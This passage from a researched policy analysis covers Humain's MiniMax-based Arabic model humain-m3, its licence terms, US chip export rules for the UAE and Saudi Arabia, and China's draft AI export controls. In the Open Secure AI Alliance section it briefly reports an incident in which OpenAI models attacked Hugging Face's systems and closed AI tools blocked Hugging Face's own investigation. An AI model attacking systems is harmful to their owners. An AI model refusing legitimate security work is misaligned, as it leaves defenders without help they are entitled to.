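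Humain had a technical reason to prefer M3 to an American open-weight model. On the software repair test SWE-bench Verified, MiniMax reported 80.5% for M3, and Nvidia reported 70.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts online, M3 scored 83.5% and Nemotron 44.4%. Each company tested its own model under its own settings, so the exact gaps are unreliable, but M3 also scored higher than Nemotron in MBZUAI's comparison for K2 Horizon.

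### Adding a trillion tokens of Arabic

humain-m3 is the result of continued pre-training on more than one trillion tokens of what Humain calls "Arabic-native content". The phrase presumably means text first written in Arabic. If so, this is a very large collection. SDAIA had 540 billion Arabic tokens for ALLaM, half of them machine translations, and the Jais developers used about 330 billion for their Llama-based model. Humain's announcement gives no sources for the text. Natural Arabic was scarce for the earlier developers, so the trillion may include several passes over the same documents.

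The formula used above for Falcon gives the extra computation:

C ≈ 6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.4 × 10²³

This is less than SDAIA needed to train a 7-billion-parameter ALLaM from scratch. The largest K2 Horizon also has 23 billion active parameters, and MBZUAI trained it on about 17.3 trillion tokens. Humain therefore got an Arabic model of similar size with about a seventeenth of the computation, because MiniMax had already done the rest. It had the model about three months after M3 came out.

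The risk is catastrophic forgetting, which SDAIA had limited by keeping more than half of ALLaM's training text in English. Humain's announcement does not give the language mix of humain-m3's training text, and it reports results only for Arabic. Those results do not show whether the model still writes code or uses tools as well as M3 does.

### Who did the training

MiniMax very probably did most of the training for humain-m3. The title of the press release from HUMAIN (2026) describes the model as "Developed by MiniMax", and the text, carried by GDN Online, describes it as "commissioned by HUMAIN and delivered by MiniMax". Some other accounts give the Saudi side more credit. *HUMAIN M3*, in the model directory LLM Reference, mentions Arabic post-training by Humain, and *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户”*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, describes a local team adapting the base model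 with its own data. The press release is better evidence because Humain had every reason to claim the work if its own staff had done it.

Neither company has said where the training took place or on which chips. It required little computation for a company like MiniMax. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, 1,000 H100s could finish it in about four days. MiniMax may have trained the model in China, since it measured the speed of its attention method on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market before the October 2023 restrictions. Or it may have rented machines in another country.

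A third possibility is that MiniMax used Humain's chips in Saudi Arabia. Humain's full allowance of 35,000 chips could in theory have finished the work in just over an hour. MiniMax did not need those chips, but if it used them, the conditions in Humain's export licence would apply to the training.

### The benchmark results

Humain reported that humain-m3 averaged 89.37% on seven public Arabic tests and ranked first on five. 华尔街见闻 gives the averages for the two American models and how far the base model trailed humain-m3, from which the base model's average can be calculated.

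| Model | Developer | Average on seven Arabic tests |
|---|---|---|
| humain-m3 | MiniMax for Humain | 89.37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 87.34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 87.30% |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | 80.34% |

The nine-point gain over M3 is more impressive than the two-point lead over the American models. M3 fell 19.7 points short of a perfect average and humain-m3 only 10.6, so the Arabic training removed almost half of the shortfall. M3 was clearly behind the American models in Arabic, and the training brought it level with them or slightly ahead.

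Humain published the scores without naming an outside tester. The test questions are public, so some of them could be in the trillion tokens of Arabic training text. Humain did not mention checking for this overlap in its announcement.

Test settings can also change scores by more than two points. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), a leaderboard, uses public tests such as MadinahQA, on Arabic grammar, and AraTrust, on trustworthiness. Its researchers turned off optional thinking modes, in which a model reasons at length before answering, excluded models that cannot run without one, and sampled at most 1,000 questions from each part of a test. A comparison that allowed long reasoning could rank the same models differently.

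The Stanford leaderboard results support Humain's choice of a Chinese base. In December 2025 the best open-weight model on the leaderboard was Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, although a specialised model from the company Arabic.AI had the highest score overall.

### Humain Node and the missing weights

Humain first offered humain-m3 through Humain Node, its platform for developers, researchers and companies that want to use AI models without running them themselves. For now Humain keeps the weights and users send requests to the model, as they would with a closed model. Humain calls this a research preview and opened it before the model's safety training was complete.

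Node is also meant to carry models from other developers. Middle East AI News reported that Humain wants customers to be able to replace one model with another while keeping the same data, security and computing arrangements. This would make a Chinese model easier to give up if Washington demanded it. But 华尔街见闻 points out that a customer who changes the base model must repeat the testing, training and adaptation, which gives MiniMax a chance of keeping Humain's business.

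Humain planned to publish humain-m3's weights under the MiniMax Community License after finishing safety training, and was aiming for October 2026. LLM Reference listed the weights as not released in the days after the launch. October has passed with no known report of a release, although Humain could have posted the files without announcing them. Until the weights are available, humain-m3 is only a planned open-weight model. M3, the Chinese model it is built on, has been open since June.

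The plan to publish the weights is a reversal for Humain, which has kept those of its 34-billion-parameter ALLaM private. But keeping humain-m3's weights private would protect it less than it protects ALLaM, since any competitor with enough Arabic text can download M3 and train it the same way. Publishing the weights also would not give large competitors a free product, because of the terms that come with them.

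### What MiniMax's licence permits

MiniMax's licence for M3 lets anyone use, change and share the model without charge for non-commercial purposes. Commercial users have further duties, which depend on revenue.

| Use of the model or a modified version | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Non-commercial research | Keep the copyright and licence notices |
| Commercial product with revenue up to $20 million a year | Display "Built with MiniMax M3" and notify MiniMax once |
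| Commercial product with higher revenue | Display the same words and get MiniMax's written permission first |
| Any military purpose | Forbidden |

These terms cover derivative works, including fine-tuned versions. If Humain publishes humain-m3 under them unchanged, a Saudi start-up that adapts the model for law firms will have to advertise MiniMax on its website or in its documentation. A Saudi bank that earns more than $20 million a year from a product based on the model will need permission from MiniMax, which is based in Shanghai. The licence doesn't set a deadline for MiniMax to answer or say when it must agree.

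The military ban covers anything that would "assist with, engage in or otherwise support any military purpose", so the Saudi defence ministry could not use the model even to plan supplies. The licence also prohibits illegal content, harm to minors, harmful disinformation and discrimination. It specifies no court or governing law, which would make a dispute between a Saudi user and MiniMax harder to settle.

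Humain may have negotiated better terms for itself as the paying customer, but its contract is not public, and other users could not rely on it. Under the published terms, MiniMax would have more control over the commercial use of humain-m3 than TII or MBZUAI has over the commercial use of its own current models. The nearest Gulf precedent for this is TII's short-lived first Falcon licence.

MiniMax changes its terms from one model to the next. Its licence for the earlier M2.7 required written permission for all commercial use (ScanCode LicenseDB, *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026*). Developers complained, and several thanked MiniMax on Hugging Face for the looser M3 licence, though one still found its definition of commercial use ambiguous. The definition covers uses "primarily intended" for commercial advantage or payment, but its examples include any service offered for a fee that relies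 on the model. A charity that charges users only to cover its costs could therefore count as commercial or non-commercial. MiniMax might loosen or tighten the terms for its next model, and a Saudi developer who wants the newest base will have to accept them.

### Reactions in Riyadh, Beijing and Washington

Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, presented the model as a way to correct the neglect of Arabic in frontier AI and did not describe it as a turn towards China. Humain has bought from other countries too. Under a deal worth hundreds of millions of euros, it and the French developer Mistral plan to develop frontier models that are strong in Arabic. Mistral AI's *mistral x humain* adds that Mistral may use Humain's data centres. Humain has also worked with the Canadian company Cohere. These deals suggest that Humain wants several suppliers rather than to align with one country. Al-Monitor's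 *Saudi Arabia taps China's MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) likewise described Saudi Arabia as deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing major American partnerships.

*Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute. He said that Chinese companies used to sell finished products abroad, whereas MiniMax had supplied a foundation on which another country could develop its own model. He called this an export of technical standards.

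MiniMax's shares rose by as much as 11.3% on the morning after the announcement but closed only 1.8% higher, according to Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3*. The article is wrong to call humain-m3 the first large language model designed specifically for Arabic, because Jais and ALLaM are both older.

华尔街见闻 saw governments as a new market for Chinese developers. It cited the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, which counted 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, 41 of them begun that year. Projects that trained an open-weight base locally had more than doubled in number since the end of 2024. The article linked this demand partly to the American directive on Fable 5, which had interrupted access to the model for almost three weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also began as a limited preview,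 and the US government controlled who could use it, according to *GPT-5.6 arrives, but only for approved partners*.

Humain may well have wanted to avoid such interruptions, but the dates do not prove it. MiniMax released M3 eleven days before the directive, and Humain has not said when it placed its order.

No American official is known to have responded publicly. This does not show that they approved, since they could have complained in private and BIS does not discuss individual licences. But Humain suffered no visible commercial penalty, and it expanded its deal with Nvidia a month after the announcement.

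### Whether the deal touched an American condition

Amin promised Washington not to buy equipment from Huawei, whereas MiniMax supplied the model on which humain-m3 is built. If Humain serves humain-m3 to a Saudi hospital, MiniMax receives no computing power.

The risk is greater if MiniMax's engineers used Humain's licensed machines to train or later maintain the model. Humain's licence may limit remote access from China, as the UAE licences did, and BIS's November 2026 rule now restricts large-scale access for Chinese companies worldwide. It is unclear how BIS would treat a Chinese contractor that used a Saudi customer's chips to build that customer's model. Humain's safest course is to have MiniMax train the model elsewhere and deliver the finished weights.

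The November 2025 memorandum's promise to protect American technology from "foreign influence" is the vaguest commitment and the easiest to interpret too broadly. An official could argue that running a Chinese model on American chips counts as foreign influence, but that would be an odd use of the term, because the software cannot alter the chips or send them anywhere.

No known US condition therefore prevented the deal, although it worked against the White House's policy on open models. It would be awkward for the US government to object, however, because American companies also serve MiniMax's models. NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M3* page offers the model for non-commercial trials, and the Californian chip maker SambaNova added it to its cloud in August.

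### China's own export controls

Humain's dependence on MiniMax also exposes it to decisions in Beijing. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three of these concern AI, including large models, agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and computing clusters. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) explains that the proposal would bar exporters from selling 14 of the 40 abroad and require a licence for the other 26.

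Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, reports the tests for large models as described by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. A model is covered if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, if it has more than 2 trillion parameters or if it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. Under separate rules, China would ban the export of models of any size trained on "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data". Both are categories in Chinese data security law.

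The draft resembles the American Diffusion Rule of January 2025 in several ways, including the number of operations.

| | American Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Chinese draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 10²⁶ operations or more | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Other tests for models | Closed weights only | Parameters, capability ranking, training data |
| Weights already published | Exempt | Exempt |
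| New open release | Exempt | Simplified licence if the technology is restricted |
| Use through an app or programming interface | Not restricted | Not restricted |

The main difference is the treatment of new open releases. China's commerce ministry promised "simplified licensing" for exports of open-source technology, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This implies that a developer would need some form of approval before publishing a restricted model. The ministry also said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. A public consultation ran until 15 November, so the final rules may differ from the draft.

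M3 is well below both numerical limits. It has about a fifth as many parameters as the limit and, like K2 Horizon, would have needed an implausible amount of training text to reach 10²⁶ operations. The capability test could still restrict a small but very good model, and its result is harder to predict because a ranking depends on who draws it up and changes with every release.

Starting on 16 October, before the rules were final, exporters had to register certain transfers. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian reported that MiniMax and DeepSeek had registered and obtained the right to publish models openly and license them abroad. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described this as state approval, while the Chinese report, IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), described it as completing a registration procedure. Neither company immediately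 confirmed the registration. People abroad had long used both companies' models, so the registration did more to secure existing business than to open a new market.

Saudi developers can keep training the copies of M3 they already have, whatever Beijing decides about its successors. M3 was public before the draft appeared, and the draft exempts technology in the public domain.

Humain may not be able to get its next model the same way. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that Beijing wants more oversight when a company transfers a model or installs it on servers abroad, and much less when foreigners use it online. Humain's deal was the kind Beijing wants to supervise. If the restrictions cover MiniMax's next flagship, MiniMax would need a Chinese licence to supply Riyadh with a version trained further on Arabic. Humain could still use the flagship through MiniMax's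 own service, but it would then depend on a foreign provider's servers, as it would with a closed American model.

In July, Chinese officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) whether to go further and restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Humain, which already needs US permission for its chips, may come to need China's permission for the models it runs on them. It could fall back on its work on ALLaM and its deal with Mistral, though neither has yet produced a published model as large as M3.

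## The July 2026 US rule for the UAE and the demand that G42 become American

In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allowed the Emirati government, G42 and several American companies to bring advanced chips into the UAE without licences. Humain still needed US licences for its chips when it announced humain-m3 that September. By exempting G42, the US government gave up its usual means of attaching conditions to the company's chips, and its demands turned to G42's ownership. G42's permission runs out on 6 April 2027, and BIS wants G42 to become an American company by then or apply again.

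### Who can receive chips without a licence

The rule took effect on 10 July 2026. BIS removed the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4, which cover concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles. It added the UAE to A:5, the group of close partners that includes the UK, South Korea and India. But BIS kept the UAE's licence requirement for advanced chips and exempted only the recipients listed in a new Supplement No. 8. It published the list with the rule in the Federal Register.

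Some of these recipients can also use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a standing permission that covers certain military items, satellites and equipment with both civilian and military uses.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence | STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | Yes | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
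| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | No, but BIS promises favourable review | No | Not applicable |
| Other companies | No, unless BIS adds them to the list | No | Not applicable |

BIS promised MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company, favourable review, but it did so in the rule's introduction, not in the regulation itself. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) advises exporters not to treat shipments involving the company as licence-free.

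Egan, Leiter and colleagues point out in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that the buyer, the final recipient and every end user of the chips must be on the list. G42 therefore can't order chips and hand them to an unlisted company.

BIS expects only about 50 fewer licence applications a year. But one application can cover billions of dollars' worth of chips, and each gave officials a chance to set conditions.

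### The conditions that BIS gave up

In the spring of 2026, the US government still made access to chips conditional on security checks. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes a statement in which the State Department promised the UAE continued access to American AI chips "with demonstrable security compliance". The department also acknowledged G42's progress on its Regulated Technology Environment, the safeguards around its American chips.

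Three months later, BIS put G42 on the list without publishing a security standard for G42 to meet. Just Security concluded that the conditions on earlier shipments, including the limits on China's remote access, had ended along with the licences. BIS partly restored those limits with its November rule on rented computing power.

G42 still has reason to keep its safeguards. If it doesn't become American, it will have to apply again, and BIS says it considers an applicant's compliance record. Morgan Lewis also expects that the safeguards some Emirati companies have already built will influence what American officials ask of others in the region.

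The rule contains no terms about AI models. BIS covers chips, servers and related software and technology, but not the publication of weights or the use of Chinese base models. The closest restriction, from May 2025, concerns training models for Chinese weapons or military intelligence. The law firm Covington says it still applies to approved recipients. An Emirati company that trains Alibaba's Qwen on Arabic text for a local hospital falls well outside this restriction.

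This is better evidence than the omissions in the 2025 announcements, because the rule is public and replaces secret conditions. The UAE could have made a private promise about models, but Just Security found no sign of new security commitments or concessions on the UAE's relationship with China. The UAE had wanted this status for years, so American officials were in a good position to ask for a say in what Abu Dhabi's developers publish, if they had wanted one.

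### What it would take to become American

BIS wrote in the introduction to the rule that G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep their approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. Some summaries, including the one by Egan and colleagues, give a slightly different date, but it is 6 April in both the introduction and the regulation.

BIS did not define "US company", as Morgan Lewis notes. The term could mean a company that is incorporated in the United States, has its headquarters there or is mostly owned by Americans. BIS may mean headquarters, since it calls the eight American companies on the list "U.S.-headquartered". When it identifies Chinese companies, however, it also considers where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. If BIS applied the same test to G42, whose parent is Sheikh Tahnoon's Royal Group, the company would still count as Emirati after moving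 its head office to Texas.

The regulation itself differs from the introduction. It makes the approval expire automatically on 6 April "absent subsequent notice by BIS", with no exception for a company that has become American. BIS would therefore have to give notice to keep the approval in force even if G42 had sold itself to American investors the day before, and it could also extend the approval if G42 had sold nothing.

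G42 may have another route, because the approval of each listed American company extends to its subsidiaries. If Microsoft, already a minority shareholder, bought a majority of G42, G42 would presumably qualify as a Microsoft subsidiary. It would gain STA as well as chips, and the April deadline would no longer matter. No buyer is publicly known.

Emirati officials had indicated that G42 planned to become mainly owned by American investors, according to The Jerusalem Post, which cited the Wall Street Journal. On 4 September, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. The options included an American majority shareholder and a new entity in the United States, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. The executives had made no final decision, and G42 declined to comment.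 No sale is known to have followed.

TNW argues that no operator can finance a multi-gigawatt campus if it has to keep earning its access to chips. That is convincing, since construction will take years and the approval lasts 270 days. But TNW goes too far in calling American ownership the only arrangement that does not need renewing. BIS can amend its list at any time, and the June directive on Fable 5 showed that the government can suddenly restrict an American company too.

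The deadline also gives G42 a reason to get as many chips as it can before April. If the approval lapses, G42 will need permission for new shipments but can keep using the chips it already has. Its buildings and power supply limit how many it can stockpile. Peng Xiao said in January that the first deliveries would serve an initial 200 megawatts of the Stargate cluster.

### What would change for G42's models

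American ownership would not by itself stop G42 from publishing models like Jais. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exclude published weights regardless of who owns the developer, and Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models under the same rules. G42 could also keep using Chinese open-weight models, which several American companies already offer customers.

Becoming American would mainly make G42 easier for the US government to regulate, and how much easier would depend on the legal form of the sale. The EAR place extra duties on any "US person", which includes companies organised under American law and their foreign branches. If G42 became such a company, it would itself need a licence to help train a model for a Chinese customer when it knew the model was for military intelligence. If American investors only bought shares in the existing Abu Dhabi company, G42 would remain an Emirati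 legal person, as would Inception, the subsidiary that develops Jais.

A more serious possibility is that the government could send an American G42 an order like the one on Fable 5 before the company released a strong model. The legal basis would be doubtful, because the letter to Anthropic concerned access to closed models, and G42 could argue in an American court that publishing weights is protected speech. But a company that depended on American chips and customers might still obey the order before challenging it in court. The order would come too late for Jais 2, which is already public.

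The new owners might affect open-weight releases more than the law would. An investor that sells access to closed models has little reason to fund free models that compete with them, while a chip or cloud company would have more reason to continue the releases.

### G42 and the Open Secure AI Alliance

On 27 July, 17 days after the rule took effect, G42 announced it was joining the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies Nvidia had brought together to develop open tools for AI security. The National (2026) counted at least 37 other members at the time, and the list in Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* has since grown to more than 100. Peng Xiao wrote that nations and companies would need open models alongside closed ones, with "security, trust and sovereign control designed in from the start".

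Nvidia based its case on a recent security incident in which OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed AI tools, but they could not distinguish the company from an attacker and blocked the work. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions taken during the attack.

GLM 5.2 comes from Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, a Chinese company on the Entity List. Nvidia, the leading supplier of American AI chips, was therefore publicly defending open models by citing one from a company whose purchases of those chips the US government restricted. An Emirati developer that used GLM could cite Nvidia's statement in its defence.

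The alliance also opposes possible US restrictions on open models. Nvidia warned that "blanket restrictions on open frontier AI systems" would weaken cyber defence, and The National reported rumours that US regulators might try to ban certain open models. G42 joined this campaign while its own chip approval was temporary, but it risked little because it was siding with its main chip supplier and with Microsoft, another member.

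G42's membership gives little indication of what it will publish. Nvidia's statement describes software that Microsoft, IBM and others are contributing, but none from G42, and it does not require members to release models. TII, MBZUAI and Humain are not listed as members.

### Where TII and MBZUAI stand

TII and MBZUAI have published the UAE's most important recent open models, but neither is on the list of approved recipients. Each would have to qualify as a government agency to receive chips without a licence, and BIS excluded state-owned corporations and agencies' contractors and grantees from that category.

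TII belongs to a government council, but it calls itself a limited liability company in its model licences, which sounds more like a state-owned corporation than an agency. MBZUAI is a state-backed university, so BIS might treat it as a grantee. Both are also institutions of Abu Dhabi, one of the UAE's seven emirates, each of which has its own government. BIS approved "government agencies of the UAE" and gave the defence ministry and armed forces as examples, but did not explain whether bodies of a single emirate count.

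The council might not be able to solve TII's problem by ordering chips in its own name. Even if the council counts as an agency, TII would be using the chips, and every end user has to be on the list.

The two institutes can still get computing power in several ways:

| Route | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Rent from G42 or a listed American company in the UAE | The provider's approval of the customer |
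| Rent in the United States or another country | The provider's approval of the customer |
| Ask BIS for a place on the list | A request for an advisory opinion, with a decision due in 30 days |
| Import chips under an ordinary licence | A licence application, with possible conditions |

The third route is new. The Commerce Secretary decides after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which BIS consults on ordinary licences, have no formal role. An institute with good political connections might therefore find this route easier than getting a licence, although BIS could still ask about its security and its Chinese ties.

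The rule leaves open whether a customer who rents chips through the cloud in the UAE counts as an end user. If it does, G42 could not rent machines to TII that it had imported without a licence, because TII is not on the list. Covington, Morgan Lewis, Egan and colleagues and the law firm Steptoe all explain that end users must be approved, but none says whether the term includes cloud customers.

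A cloud customer probably does not count as an end user. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item. A cloud customer uses the chip but never receives it, and BIS has long treated the rental of computing power as a service. Counting cloud customers as end users would also defeat the purpose of the rule, since Microsoft and Oracle would be building Emirati data centres that hardly any Emirati customer could use. BIS would also have had much less need for its November rule about Chinese companies that rent chips if remote customers already counted as end users.

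On this reading, TII and MBZUAI can train models on Emirati machines without dealing with BIS. They depend on the provider instead, and if G42's approval lapses in April, fewer new chips could be available to them. No known term in the rule would let a provider's approval depend on what its customers publish.

### Why BIS changed the rule

In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justifies the rule by citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support for Operation Epic Fury (the American military campaign against Iran), and its reaffirmed promise of matching investment in the United States. In the rule, BIS also describes the UAE as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and the source of over $1 trillion of investment in the United States.

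Sheikh Tahnoon and other officials had approached the White House directly after the war began, The Jerusalem Post reported. They cited India, which gained better trade treatment after it became a major defence partner in 2016. In May Ambassador Al Otaiba also argued, of American technology, "We are not hedging, we are not diversifying, we're doubling down on it," as quoted by The National (2026). This was a fair description of the country's AI chips but a less accurate one of its models, since MBZUAI was then developing K2 Horizon partly with text generated by Chinese models.

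Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative research organisation, told the Wall Street Journal that help in a war is a good reason to reward a partner but does not show that its data centres are secure.

### Senator Warren's objections

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected on the day of the announcement. In the committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), she called the decision a "corrupt deal" and demanded that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, testify. She pointed to Sheikh Tahnoon's 49% stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, and said Trump had made $263 million in connection with the deal. According to the Senate Banking Democrats, the investment came four days before Trump took office and was followed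 by at least ten policy actions that benefited the UAE.

Warren set out the security case in a letter to Lutnick on 5 August, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. She wrote that the UAE, unlike every other country in A:5, belongs to none of the four international groups that coordinate export controls on nuclear supplies, missiles, chemical and biological materials, and conventional arms and related technology. BIS's own table supports her, since it lists the UAE in A:5 but in none of the four groups. She also cited the UAE's long history as a transit point for smuggled technology and press reports that the administration had overruled its own export control staff.

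In her letter, she overstated the licence-free access G42 gained by saying it covered AI chips "and other sensitive U.S. technology". BIS approved G42 only for advanced computing items. The wider permission goes to government agencies and the American companies.

The White House denied any conflict of interest. Jacob Helberg of the State Department had answered similar criticism from Democrats at a hearing in February. According to TNW, he said the Democrats were wrong to assume that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, because the US wanted to export AI chips anyway. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its ties to China. In July, Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the rule "inaccurate" and said the decision would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen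 AI security*). BIS pointed to its export control officer in the UAE and its work with the local authorities.

These replies do not fully answer Warren. The war and the investments could explain the rule without any improper influence, and nobody has shown that the cryptocurrency deal caused it. But the administration could have sold chips under licences, as it did in 2025, so Helberg's argument does not explain why the UAE needed to be exempt from the licence requirement. One export control officer also does not replace conditions that applied to every licensed shipment.

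Warren, the administration's best-known critic on this subject, asked Lutnick seven questions, mainly about diversion, the role of other departments and Chinese access to G42's chips. Like the administration, she focused on hardware and who could use it, and none of her questions concerned the models that Emirati institutions train or publish.

### Saudi Arabia stays under licences

No other country in the Middle East received the same treatment, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). Saudi Arabia remained in group D:4, so Humain still needed licences for its chips, and BIS could attach new conditions to each licence.

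Just Security doubts that this difference can last and expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for similar status. Morgan Lewis also sees the Emirati rule as a likely template. But a demand for American ownership would be harder for Humain to accept than for G42, because under the strictest definition the Saudi state would have to give up control of Humain.

Humain therefore had more to gain than G42 from pleasing American officials in the summer of 2026, for its next licence and for any request for better status. Eight weeks after BIS upgraded the UAE, Humain announced the model it had commissioned from MiniMax.

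## Comparing the cases: can chip conditions control what is released?

Humain chose a Chinese base model while it still needed American licences for its chips. MBZUAI gave up its Chinese base model, although it held no known chip licence of its own. Taken separately, the two cases suggest opposite answers about American influence, so the table compares the main Gulf releases since 2023. "Own" means the developer trained the model from scratch or built it on one of its earlier models.

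| Date | Release | Developer | Base model and country | Licence | US chip condition at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Falcon 40B | TII | Own, UAE | Royalty licence, then Apache 2.0 | No licence needed for the UAE |
| August 2023 | Jais 13B | Inception and partners | Own, UAE | Apache 2.0 | Nvidia needs licences for some Middle Eastern sales |
| September 2023 | Falcon 180B | TII | Own, UAE | TII licence with hosting limit | Nvidia needs licences for some Middle Eastern sales |
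| August 2024 | Jais 70B | Inception and partners | Llama 2, United States | Apache 2.0 | Licence for each large order; G42's contract with Microsoft |
| February 2025 | ALLaM 7B preview | SDAIA | Own, Saudi Arabia | Separate licence, terms unclear | Licence for each large order; Diffusion Rule caps due in May |
| May 2025 | Falcon-H1 34B | TII | Own, UAE | Falcon licence | Licence for each large order |
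| August 2025 | ALLaM 34B | Humain | Own, Saudi Arabia | Weights private | Humain waiting for its first licence |
| September 2025 | K2 Think | MBZUAI | Qwen2.5, China | Apache 2.0 | Licence for each large order |
| December 2025 | K2-V2 | MBZUAI | Own, UAE | Apache 2.0 | G42 licensed on secret conditions; no known licence for MBZUAI |
| December 2025 | Jais 2 | Inception and partners | Own, UAE | Apache 2.0 | G42 licensed on secret conditions |
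| January 2026 | Falcon H1R 7B | TII | Own, UAE | Falcon licence | G42 licensed on secret conditions; no known licence for TII |
| September 2026 | K2 Horizon | MBZUAI | Own, UAE | Apache 2.0 | G42 exempt until April 2027; MBZUAI not on the list |
| September 2026 | humain-m3 | Humain and MiniMax | MiniMax-M3, China | MiniMax licence planned | Humain licensed on secret conditions |

### Did openness change after each bargain?

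If chip conditions bind developers, the developers' openness should change after each deal with Washington. TII dropped its hosting limit seven months after the October 2023 chip rule. Inception and its partners kept Apache 2.0 for Jais through the break with Huawei, the Microsoft investment and G42's chip licence. MBZUAI later published most of its data and code as well as its weights. Humain kept ALLaM 34B private while it waited for its chip licence, and after getting one it announced plans to publish humain-m3.

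The one possible step towards secrecy is Falcon-Emirati, which TII offered through its own chat service in October 2026. But it is a small model for a local dialect, so TII is unlikely to have been hiding it from American officials.

TII loosened its terms a year before the White House began encouraging open models in July 2025, and MBZUAI's technical reasons for leaving Qwen were unrelated to the White House. Washington might have wanted more openness, but that doesn't appear to explain either decision.

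The table would not show a model that a developer held back out of fear. SDAIA and Humain are known to have kept two large ALLaM models private, and commercial reasons explain the more recent decision well. All the Gulf models were also trained with far fewer than the 10²⁶ operations at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled closed weights. American officials have never had to react to a Gulf release that they considered dangerous, and they might behave differently if they had to.

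### Did Chinese base models disappear?

If chip conditions control what is released, Chinese bases should also disappear among developers that hold American approvals. G42 and Humain are the two Gulf model developers with known approvals for their own chips. G42 had no Chinese base to give up, because Jais never had one. Humain had none before its licence but announced one less than ten months afterwards, the opposite of the prediction. The timing of MBZUAI's switch away from a Chinese base fits, but the university must have started training K2-V2 before BIS approved G42's chips.

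Two companies are a small sample, so it helps to compare them with the government-backed AI projects that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) tracks in its Sovereign AI Index. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, about 59 of the 184 projects (32%) develop or adapt models. About 40% of these model projects train from scratch, and most of the projects that disclose a base model fine-tune a foreign open-weight one. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) found that three-fifths of the foreign bases were American. Meta's Llama was the most common, and Google's Gemma and France's Mistral tied for second.

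Chinese base models were rare before 2025. By mid-2026 CNAS had found them in six countries: Alibaba's Qwen in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE, and a model from the Chinese company 01.AI in Kazakhstan. humain-m3 came too late for this count and would make Saudi Arabia the seventh country. The UAE is presumably on the list because of K2 Think, which MBZUAI has since replaced. If so, the count is a better guide to what governments have tried than to what they depend on now.

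Singapore and Thailand adopted Qwen when BIS was not enforcing chip licences for either country. In November 2026 BIS imposed a licence requirement on both, along with Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil. Morrison Foerster reported that BIS cited the risk of diversion. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil are not among the countries where CNAS found Chinese base models, so a country's choice of model does not seem to have determined whether it was included.

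### Fear of losing the next approval

A licence can influence a developer even if it has no written term about models, because a company that needs more chips next year has reason to please the officials who approve them. G42 has to become American or requalify by April 2027. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, hoped in October 2025 to expand to 400,000 chips, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Humain plans not to use Huawei chips to gain US approval*. The next month, BIS gave Humain its first approval, for 35,000 chips, less than a tenth of that number.

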